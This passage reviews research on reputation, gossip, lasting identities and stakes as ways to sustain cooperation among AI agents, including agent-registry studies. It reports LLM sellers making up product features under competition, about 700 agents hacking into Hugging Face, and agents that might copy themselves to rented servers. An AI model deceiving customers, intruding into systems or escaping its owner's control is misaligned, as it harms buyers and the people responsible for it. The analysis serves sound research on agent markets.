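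The designers supplied a good deal here by telling the agents which behaviour counted as a contribution and building in a penalty for falling behind the group. No agent had to learn to reward a good reputation or punish a bad one, because the penalty was part of each agent's own reward. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that their model requires everyone to know in advance that they ought to clean the river. They also noted that by the end of training the internal penalty was small compared with the points from apples, and argued that it had mainly nudged the agents into discovering cleaning. That may be right, but the penalty would also be small if the agents were keeping up with the group to avoid it.

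The agents discovered for themselves how to share the work, since their reward included no term for taking turns. Groups could have divided the river into territories, but both agents and people took turns more when they were identifiable. On a scale from 0 to 1, turn-taking rose from 0.56 to 0.75 among agents and from 0.58 to 0.62 among people. The study is good evidence that learners can find a way to satisfy a reputational motive, but it provides little evidence about where the motive or the standard of good conduct could come from.

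### Learning how to judge

To acquire a whole norm, agents also have to learn the assessment rule. Anastassacos and colleagues tried this by having a randomly chosen agent label both players after each game. This judge received no direct reward, so it could benefit only if its labels helped keep the population cooperating, which also depended on every other agent. Without seeds or introspection, the agents learned to defect before the labels had acquired any meaning. When seeds made up half the population, the learners still cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Seeds and introspection together raised cooperation to 80%.

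In those runs the agents agreed on image scoring about 75% of the time. They did learn a rule, though half the population was fixed and the internal reward already favoured cooperation. Image scoring is the simplest useful rule, and the agents did not find the justified refusals that make the leading eight robust.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used no seeds. Their method, LR2, gave each of 400 agents on a grid one neural network for playing against its four neighbours and another for rating them between 0 and 1. The rating network learned from how well its agent did after the neighbours had adjusted to their ratings, with a penalty for disagreeing with the ratings that others gave. A moderate penalty worked best. Disagreement between assessors can undermine a norm, but too much pressure to conform also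 reduced cooperation when the temptation to defect was strong.

The crucial step was how ratings affected the players. An agent with reputation P received

payoff × [β + (1 − β)P],

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that β is 0.5, mutual cooperation pays 1 and exploiting a cooperator pays 1.3. An exploiter with a rating of 0 keeps only 0.65, while a cooperator with a rating of 1 keeps the full 1. Once agents rate defectors low, the dilemma has gone. The agents did learn to do that, giving defectors less than 0.1 on average and cooperators about 0.75 even in one of the harder games. But they did not have to learn that a high rating was worth having.

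Ren and colleagues tested how much this mattered by letting agents see the ratings without the ratings affecting their rewards. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in two prisoner's dilemmas. In both, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0.

| | Exploiter gets 1.1, victim −0.1 | Exploiter gets 1.3, victim −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Ratings visible only | 95% | 0% |
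| Ratings change rewards | 100% | 98% |

The 95% result is some of the best evidence for learned norms, because those agents could benefit from a rating only through better treatment by their neighbours. However, they played the same four neighbours throughout an episode, so direct reciprocity may have helped. In the harder game, the altered reward explains the whole result. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also criticises LR2 for building in the value of a good reputation. It adds that the published code uses a different formula by default, which adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff. On the paper's own scale, that makes a perfect rating worth as much as mutual cooperation with all four neighbours.

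Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed reputation from the reward. Each agent in their method, COOPER, holds an opinion of every other agent between −1 and 1, starting at 0. The agent first blends its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network, then chooses an action, and then revises its opinion of its partner based on their last two games together. During training, the learning signal from the game's payoffs passes back through the choice of action to the opinion behind it, so the agent changes how it forms opinions if a different opinion of its partner would have led to a better move.

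Song and colleagues found that in populations of ten, norms and cooperation emerged together across several types of network when all the agents were learning. COOPER comes closer than the earlier methods to learning a complete norm, but it also trains agents to keep their blended opinions close to their neighbours' average. Song and colleagues define a norm as a consistent way of evaluating others across the population, so this training directly encourages part of what they set out to find. It can't explain the cooperation by itself, because agents could agree just as well by all thinking badly of one another. A more likely rival explanation is the agents' memory of past games with each partner, which lets them repay a partner directly without relying on anyone else's opinion.

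### Learning from payoffs alone

*The Reciprocity Gradient* describes an attempt to do without any added reward, seed or pressure to agree. The method addresses the trouble ordinary learners have tracing the effects of their own conduct. If agent A helps B, B's report raises A's reputation, which may lead C to help A much later, after many unrelated events have also affected A's payoff. The method has A model how the others act and report, using only public observations. A then uses those models to calculate how a small change in its behaviour would affect its own payoff.

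For the shortest such chain, the effect of giving slightly more is

−c + b × (rise in reputation per unit given) × (rise in later help per unit of reputation).

Longer chains add more products of the same kind, and the method sums them automatically. The method also lets the agent learn what to report about others, since its reports affect their reputations, and therefore how other agents treat them and how they behave later.

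In the main test, one learner faced an unconditional defector and an agent that cooperated more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner learned to both act and report conditionally, and earned 99% of the full-cooperation payoff. Standard learning methods and LR2 learned to give almost nothing to anyone. Against opponents that used stern judging, the first learner's method kept its payoff at 93–95% of the reference payoff as the population grew from 5 to 30.

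The result was weaker when no pair met twice and reputation was the only link between agents. The payoff fell to 79% of the reference. The learner still learned to act on reputations, but it no longer learned to judge donors and made the same report whatever they had done. A population most needs informative reports under these conditions. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, the learner also exploited partners in good standing for the highest payoff in the game, so it profited from the others' norm while only partly obeying it.

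*The Reciprocity Gradient* leaves the learner's reward unchanged, but it fills the rest of the population with agents that already respond to reputation or always defect. If nobody gives more to an agent with a better reputation, the last factor in the formula is zero, so the whole product is zero and only −c remains. Even a learner that perfectly traced every consequence of its actions would then learn to refuse. Better tracing can help an agent fit into an existing norm, but a population of such learners would need some other source of variation to start one, such as the lucky batches that Geng and colleagues described. The paper does not test a whole population learning this way from a random start.

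## The case for gossip among language-model agents

Even the most capable learner in the last section needed other agents that already responded to reputation. Language models may respond to it from the start, because their training text is full of people judging one another and acting on what they hear. Some researchers therefore expect language-model agents to sustain cooperation by talking about one another, without a central authority to score or punish their conduct. The idea builds on a 2024 study in which agents could see one another's records but could not gossip.

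### Cooperation across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether indirect reciprocity could develop as successful agents passed on their strategies. Each run had 12 agents that used the same model and started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents were donors and chose how much to give up, and their recipients received twice that amount. Agents then switched roles. They never met the same partner again and didn't know how many rounds there would be. If every donor had given everything, the average agent would have finished with 30,720 units.

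Before play began, each agent wrote a strategy. The richer half of the population survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. A donor could see what its recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This let the donor distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one, which image scoring cannot do.

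Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average over the generations. In the best run of each model, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by about 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Claude failed to develop cooperation in two of its five runs, in which first-generation agents gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspected that a population starting below some threshold of generosity will inevitably end in mutual defection. The theory predicts such a threshold, but five runs are too few to locate it.

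In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and became poorer. Claude agents ended up richer than in the first version, but they punished in only about one encounter in 1,700, so the punishments themselves can't explain the gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, since Claude's results varied widely between runs.

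Zhu and colleagues object that Vallinder and Hughes's study gave agents central access to one another's histories. The experimenters supplied accurate records, so no agent had to report anything and none could lie. Zhu and colleagues also object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of fixed length, but that objection is less convincing because the agents did not know the length. Vallinder and Hughes suggested letting recipients write reviews of donors as a next step.

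### Private opinions and cut ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), let the agents keep the records and make the judgments. After an interaction in their system, RepuNet, an agent writes a short description of the other agent, gives that agent a score between −1 and 1, and updates a description of its own reputation. It then uses its opinion of the other agent to decide whether to keep it as a partner.

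An agent can also gossip after an encounter, usually because it is pleased or annoyed, and it chooses who hears the gossip. The listener rates the report's credibility on a five-point scale, considering the speaker's reputation and how much of the gossip it heard earlier seemed unreliable. It then updates its opinion of the agent discussed and can cut its tie with that agent. Gossip can't create a tie, because agents connect only after meeting directly.

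The experiments used 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents talked in pairs and decided whether to join a voluntary electricity-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but benefited the community. The third was a trust game in which a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment and could break the agreement once the investor had paid. The table gives the rate of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

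| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With RepuNet, well-regarded agents formed dense clusters and cut off those with poor reputations. Ren, Fu and colleagues found that RepuNet also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

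However, these figures are better evidence for partner choice and remembered opinions than for gossip. Removing gossip worsened results by only two to four percentage points, about as much as the reported margins of error. In a population of 20, agents can learn a lot about one another directly. About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, so agents seldom used it to warn one another. Gossip may matter more in a large market where most encounters are between strangers, but RepuNet's experiments did not test this.

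Zhu and colleagues' main objection to RepuNet is that its experiments included altruists. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten agents as self-interested and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. In the electricity scenario, some of the altruists' descriptions mentioned an interest in joining the programme. But altruists alone did not sustain cooperation, since the cooperation rate without RepuNet was far below 50%. With RepuNet, the overall rate was 93%, so if all agents played equally often, the selfish ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. RepuNet therefore seems to have changed how selfish agents behaved, but in a population where altruists could reward them for cooperating.

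### A judgment in one of five tones

Zhu and colleagues used neither altruistic agents nor records kept by the experimenters. Their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), is the fullest test so far of whether gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested language models. The agents played the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. After each donor's choice, the recipient acted as witness, picking one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writing a message of up to 150 words about the donor. Every message went into a permanent log that all agents could read. Before acting, a donor could consult this log, its memory of its own encounters and its earlier reflections on how to maximise its payoff.

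Each population had nine agents running on the same model. No two agents could meet twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor directly. The game lasted 36 encounters, which let each of the 36 possible pairs meet once, and each agent was a donor four times. The agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule against meeting twice, because nine agents eventually run out of new partners.

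Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, which they divided into chat models and reasoning models, with five random seeds per condition. The table gives the share of donors' choices that were cooperative.

| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
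| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip. With gossip, all of them cooperated at least 60% of the time when the game had no known end. The effect is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the weaker models is unreliable because the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen were above 20 percentage points. These errors were large because some of the two models' populations cooperated and others didn't.

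The messages worked much as the theory requires. Most models praised donors that cooperated. When a donor defected, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models tended to describe the defection neutrally. Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never gossiped, and the others cooperated with it less as bad reports accumulated. Most models earned more than a pair of colluding liars.

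Gossip worked less reliably in other games. When five agents could gossip in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 100% for DeepSeek's reasoning mode to 17% for Llama. In a repeated investment game, gossip raised the average investment by DeepSeek's reasoning mode from nothing to 70% of its resources, but Kimi invested nothing with or without gossip.

The experiment closest to real commerce simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could supply high quality at a cost of 1 or low quality at no cost, and buyers could pay 3 for a customised product, pay 1 for a standard one or refuse to buy. If a buyer ordered a customised product, the seller earned 3 and the buyer gained 0 when quality was low, while the seller earned 2 and the buyer gained 3 when it was high. Buyers then posted reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products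 from 11% to 99% and the share of customised orders from 8% to 95%. With o4-mini, sellers supplied high quality about 82% of the time even without reviews, but reviews raised the share of customised orders from 27% to 72%. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews did not make the market better off overall.

ALIGN has no central judge, but it sends every message to all agents and keeps it in a central log, which somebody would have to host and protect in a real market. Zhu and colleagues propose an external store from which agents retrieve only the messages about their current partner, much as customers look up reviews. That would be practical, but the company running the store would have some of the power that gossip was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues also call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

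### What words add to a signal

Reinforcement learners struggled partly because they had to agree on what a label meant, whereas words come with shared meanings. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing each of ALIGN's messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Agents had no agreed interpretation of the digits in one version, while in the other they all knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning.

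| | Words | Digits, no agreed meaning | Digits, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 19% | 36% |

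Across the eight models, cooperation averaged 86% with words, 43% with unexplained digits and 77% with explained ones. With unexplained digits, the o4-mini agents could send a sensible signal but couldn't count on others to act on it. One recipient, for example, sent a 0 after a defection to deter others, but the donor had defected because it saw no guarantee that anybody would reward a 1.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace open-ended gossip, since four models did worse with binary signals even when their meaning was agreed. The evidence is weak. With only five runs per model, none of the four drops is much larger than its statistical uncertainty, and half the models did at least as well with explained digits as with words. Most of the benefit of words in this game seems to come from their shared meaning, which a market operator could give to digits by publishing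 a rating scale. The donation game may also be too simple to show other benefits of words. A donor either helps or refuses, so there is little to explain, whereas someone reviewing a late delivery might need to explain whose fault it was.

The shared meanings come from training. *The Reciprocity Gradient* points out that ALIGN's agents draw on social reasoning their models already have. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the norms may vary between languages and cultures.

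### Stronger reasoning and cooperation

Zhu and colleagues also contest earlier research suggesting that models with stronger reasoning are less cooperative in social dilemmas. They argue that these models respond to incentives and are not inherently selfish. The models defect when no one will find out or when they know which round is the last, and they cooperate when a good reputation gains them more than they give up to maintain it. Chat models, by contrast, often cooperate even when it isn't in their interest.

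DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini fit this description closely. They almost always defected at γ = 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2 for these payoffs, cooperated at least 80% of the time at γ = 0.5, and nearly always cooperated at γ = 0.99. GPT-4o Mini cooperated at least 96% of the time in all the gossip conditions, whether or not cooperation made sense. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small open models were similarly insensitive. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than when partners were shuffled, but most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more when partners were shuffled.

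The division between chat and reasoning models is less clear than claimed. Kimi cooperated 52% of the time at γ = 0.1, when it should have defected, and two of the chat models always defected when the last round was known. Zhu and colleagues list Kimi and Qwen as reasoning models, but call them weaker reasoners to explain why both stopped cooperating in a version without reflections. The fairest comparison is between the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1, which share an underlying model. In the donation game with gossip, they differed clearly only at γ = 0.1, where the chat mode cooperated 27% of the time and the reasoning mode never did. The differences were larger in other games with gossip. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning mode cooperated 100% of the time and the chat mode 68%. In the market, buyers ordered customised products 95% of the time in reasoning mode and 46% in chat mode. This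 comparison supports the claim, but it involves only one model.

However, the prompts may have exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of model. They included advice on finding an equilibrium, such as working backwards from a known last round, which leads directly to defection. Without this advice, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated fully in the donation game with no known end. But Zhu and colleagues do not report removing the advice in games with a known end, where agents may have defected partly because of it.

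If the claim is right, better models should make gossip more effective where reputation has lasting value, and less effective as an agent gets closer to leaving a market. Newer models have replaced the ones used in all three projects, so this prediction needs testing.

### Choosing partners and competing to be chosen

ALIGN assigned partners at random, so its agents could punish a defector only by refusing to help it. In many real settings, agents will also choose whom to work with, and they may not base that choice on past conduct. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents chose between equally capable partners with different personalities. Agents with no assigned personality mostly chose conscientious partners. Conscientious agents mostly passed over other conscientious agents and recruited partners described as vigilant or open. The experiment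 didn't involve reputations, but it suggests that language models can choose partners according to preferences that nobody intended. An agent with an attractive self-description might therefore win partners that its record does not justify.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, with 975 participants in total, in which people and language models competed for human partners. In each round, a human selector with 10 points asked two candidates the same question and read their replies. The selector could then keep the points or invest them in one candidate, who received triple the amount and returned as much as they had decided to. Groups that included bots had five human selectors, five human candidates and five GPT-4o bots. The researchers told the bots the rules but gave them no strategy.

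The bots were much better partners. When selectors could not tell who was a bot, bots returned 19.1 points on average and human candidates 11.4. Bots also kept their promises more reliably. Yet selectors chose bots 41% of the time and people 45% of the time, and otherwise kept their points. The bots' replies were more than twice as long as the human candidates', so a selector could have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds by picking the longer reply. Even in the second half of the game, selectors found that candidate in only 63% of rounds. They had noticed that some candidates were generous, but they gave human candidates part of the credit for the bots' behaviour.

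In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the bots. Selectors avoided them at first, but came to prefer them after learning how each kind of candidate behaved. A third experiment with twice as many rounds broadly confirmed this. The label served as a reputation signal for the whole group, and selectors needed it to apply what they had learned to the right candidates.

These experiments provide little support for the idea that competition for partners makes selfish agents behave better. The bots were generous without being instructed to be, and the researchers did not let them learn during the game. Human candidates could adapt but hardly did. In the first experiment, those competing with unlabelled bots returned about as much as candidates in groups without bots, who averaged 12.3 points. All the candidates were anonymous and there was no gossip, so returning a generous sum in one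 round did not make a person more likely to be recognised and chosen in the next.

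## The case for lasting identities and financial stakes

On the internet, unlike in the experiments described so far, people can easily drop a bad record and come back under a new name. Owners of software agents can automate this process, called re-entry. Some researchers therefore argue that a reputation restrains an agent only if the agent cannot easily discard it, and that agents with identities that are easy to replace also need to have money at stake.

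If new identities are easy to create, one party can also run many at once and have them praise one another or attack a rival. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

### Why newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how cooperation is affected when players can re-enter under a new identifier. In their model, members of a large population meet at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier.

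If identifiers are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rule in the previous period. But when new identifiers are free, a player can defect, earn 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer, and everybody will still cooperate with them. Ending all cooperation after one defection would remove the incentive to do this, but that punishment is as fragile here as in the donation game, and a single malicious player could trigger it.

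The workable solution is to treat newcomers badly. Under a strategy called "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them with probability q. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α and then risks losing 2. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α and may gain an extra 1. Being a newcomer instead of an established player therefore costs q(2 − α) in a period. A player who defects gains 1 now and bears this cost only if still in the game next period, so defection does not pay if

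(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each period, q has to be at least 0.58, so established players cheat newcomers in nearly three out of five meetings. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. The average loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Real markets have similar customs. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and in one online market for playing cards, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

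An entry fee would make the dues explicit. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each period, so a cooperator can expect to earn about 10 in total, and rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee must be above 100 to stop a rich player from defecting and paying again, but no poor player would pay that much to earn 10. Friedman and Resnick concluded that the best fee will often shut out some players and still fail to deter the wealthiest. This is a serious problem for a market where a student's agent may compete with a large company's.

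Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an intermediary gives to each person at most once per community. People may still use disposable names, but others will defect against anyone who does. The intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify an identifier without learning who uses it. This system restores full cooperation without revealing anyone's real name, provided that the intermediary can tell people apart when they apply.

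### When cheating pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modeled this problem for agents that sell services. An agent's reputation has a level, which is how well customers have rated the agent, and a depth, which is how much evidence supports the rating. Both attract business. In the simulations, the volume of business was the square root of the product of level and depth, so an agent with a perfect rating but a depth of 0.04 got only a fifth as much business as one with a perfect rating and a full record.

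An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. An agent that cheats instead takes a share θ of the business, then pays κR to establish a new identity or rebuild its old one. The market may also require a stake, a deposit of κS per unit of business that an agent loses if it cheats. The stake also costs honest agents an amount a for each unit of money deposited, because they could have used that money elsewhere.

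In a single period, cheating brings (θ − κS)v − κR and honesty brings (f − aκS)v, leaving aside the cost of effort. Cheating therefore produces an immediate gain if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.1, v = 1, κR = 0.2 and a = 0.05, an agent without a stake earns 0.3 by cheating and 0.1 by being honest, so it gains 0.2 by cheating. Each 0.1 of stake reduces that gain by 0.095, so a stake of about 0.21 removes it. If new identities were free, the stake would have to be twice as large. An agent with half as much business would gain nothing by cheating even without a stake, because the extra 0.2 it took would only cover the cost of a new identity. The real gain from cheating may be somewhat higher, because a cheat also saves what an honest agent spends on doing the work well.

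Gatta and colleagues use this test as a simple benchmark that leaves out future income. Their fuller model adds this income, which depends on how reputation changes after honest work and after cheating. An agent may fail the simple test and still have good reason to stay honest. Suppose that reputation changes very slowly and that a new identity attracts almost no business. Without a stake, the honest agent in the example earns 0.1 in every period, which is worth 0.1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the total is 1, more than the 0.3 from cheating. At γ = 0.5 it is only 0.2, so the agent does better by cheating. The discount factor is higher for an agent whose customers arrive more often, since it waits less time for the next fee.

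### More to lose and more to steal

A better reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both what it can earn by staying honest and what it can steal by cheating. Under the same simplifying assumptions, each extra unit of business adds f/(1 − γ) to the value of staying honest and θ to the proceeds of cheating. With the numbers above, these are 1 and 0.5 at γ = 0.9, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.2 and 0.5, so the agents with the best reputations have the strongest incentive to cheat. A buyer who relies on ratings alone would choose those agents, and an agent planning to cheat has good reason to build up its rating first.

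Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally more attractive when an agent could keep its old name, with a lower rating but a long record, than when it had to start again from almost nothing. This complicates the usual worry about cheaters returning under new names. Starting again is a heavy penalty if buyers ignore newcomers. An agent with thousands of good ratings may prefer to keep its name after a theft, particularly if the market simply averages ratings, because another bad one barely changes the average.

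Stakes have drawbacks even when they prevent cheating. In the model, honest agents put less effort into their work as the required stake rises, because each new piece of business ties up more money and so earns them less. In the example, a stake of 0.21 costs an honest agent about a tenth of its fee. If the money has very profitable uses elsewhere, a higher stake can make cheating relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. However, in the limiting case that Gatta and colleagues solved exactly, a higher stake never made cheating the better choice for an agent that would otherwise have been honest. They recommend setting the stake no higher than needed to prevent cheating, and reducing its cost by paying interest on it or accepting assets with few other uses.

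In the model, an agent that cheats automatically loses its stake. In practice, someone has to decide whether the agent cheated, which is easier if the stake backs a single checkable claim, as a warrant does.

### Registries for agents

Developers are already building identity and reputation systems for agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. The most prominent is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain proposed in August 2025. It has three registries. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. A reputation registry stores customer feedback, with tags for what each score measures. A validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who put up a stake and rerun the job.

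The system went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three blockchains up to 13 May and found no working validation registry on any of them. Agents had identities and ratings by then, but they lacked this registry, the part of the design that could put a stake behind the quality of their work.

These identities last only in a limited sense. Nobody can erase an identity's history, but its owner can register a new one. Ethereum's published specification also makes each identity a transferable token, so an owner can sell it to someone who did nothing to earn its ratings. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the registered identity does not cover the language model behind the agent. An owner could therefore change the model and keep the identity, and the old ratings would be poor evidence of how the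 agent will behave.

A companion proposal from February 2026, ERC-8183, covers payment. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, a client deposits the money in escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund the payment. In terms of their model, escrow should lower θ, because the agent cannot take the client's money and deliver nothing. However, both sides then depend on the evaluator's honesty.

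### How people use and abuse the registries

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains. Their figures show how little the ratings are worth so far.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
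| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The main safeguard is a rule that owners and operators may not review their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule by opening a new wallet. One version of the specification required agents to authorise reviewers in advance, though it stated that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The deployed contracts do not require this authorisation.

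False reviewers can also destroy a reputation. The system's built-in summary is a plain average, and reviewers may enter almost any number. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Some of the flagged reviewers seem to have lowered scores. On BNB Smart Chain, among agents that still had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points, but on Ethereum it lowered the median agent's score by 11 points.

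Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. This evidence is circumstantial, since a platform that sets up wallets for its users could produce the same pattern. But in the largest groups, reviewers also gave many agents the same few scores and tags, which looks more like automation than honest reviewing. Most of the registered agents were placeholders, and little money was at stake. Of the agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, half had received $0.70 or less. Although $0.70 was still 259 times the cost of manipulating a score, the researchers did not establish whether anyone had lost money as a result. Their findings are much stronger evidence that the ratings are unreliable than that fraud is common.

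Many of the proposed repairs would make it more expensive to influence an agent's reputation. Xiong and colleagues suggest tying each review to a payment or completed task, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder, and requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes their review. They also want context-specific records. The same field can now hold a rating out of 5, a rating out of 100 or an agent's revenue in dollars, so an overall average may be meaningless. Under their proposal, a public list would define the unit and range for each tag, and the system would combine only scores with the same tag. Buyers could then check an agent's record for the kind of work they need.

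### Penalties based on complaints

A platform that controls how many buyers each seller reaches can punish a bad reputation by showing that seller to fewer buyers, without asking for a stake. But it often can't check whether sellers are telling the truth. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only customers' complaints. In their simulated market, language-model sellers wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Even when instructed to be honest, the models made up product features at rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure.

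After each round, the platform lowers a seller's rating by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here r is the seller's current rating, from 0 to 1, and D is the rate of complaints. The threshold τ allows for the mistaken complaints that even honest sellers receive, so a seller incurs no penalty until D exceeds τ. The constant c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with higher ratings. Yang and colleagues arrived at about 0.075 for τ and 3.6 for λ. If 17.5% of buyers complain, a seller rated 0.2 loses 0.17c and a seller rated 0.9 loses 0.42c.

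Yang and colleagues justify penalising trusted sellers more heavily for the same complaints by arguing that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it misleads them. Their value of λ implies that misled customers of a top-rated seller complain less than a quarter as often as those of a seller with the lowest rating. This figure comes from an assumption about trust, and a platform could not confirm it from complaints alone because it never learns which buyers the seller misled. If the assumption is wrong, the platform would punish its top-rated sellers too much or too little.

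With all four models tested, the penalty gave better combined results for consumers and honest sellers than any other practical policy the researchers compared. It worked partly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, which protects buyers even if those sellers keep lying. Yang and colleagues also tried to change what the sellers wrote. After any round in which a seller's rating fell, they added a short note reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its behavior. Sellers then made up far fewer features. Sellers whose ratings could not fall kept making up features freely, and explaining the reputation rule in the prompt was not enough to produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

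These results support the sceptics' claim that a rating restrains an agent only if it costs the agent something, although the cost here was lost sales rather than a deposit. They also suggest that a language model may need help to connect the loss with its own conduct. But each seller in this market kept a single rating from round to round. A seller that could register again for free might escape the penalty, unless buyers distrusted new sellers.

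### Agents without owners

Most agents have an owner whom a court can hold responsible, so the owner has a reason to restrain the agent even if the agent has nothing to lose. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) gives the example of about 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to the company. The Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project, is meant to make other agents traceable to their owners.

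Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues that this approach fails for an agent that controls its own money and has copied itself to a rented server, and proposes a credit system for such agents. As Lopez acknowledges, nobody has documented an agent like this. If one existed, it would have no owner to sue, so its record and its money might be all it could lose. A credit system would be especially vulnerable to the usual problem of re-entry, because an agent that can copy itself could probably also open a new account.

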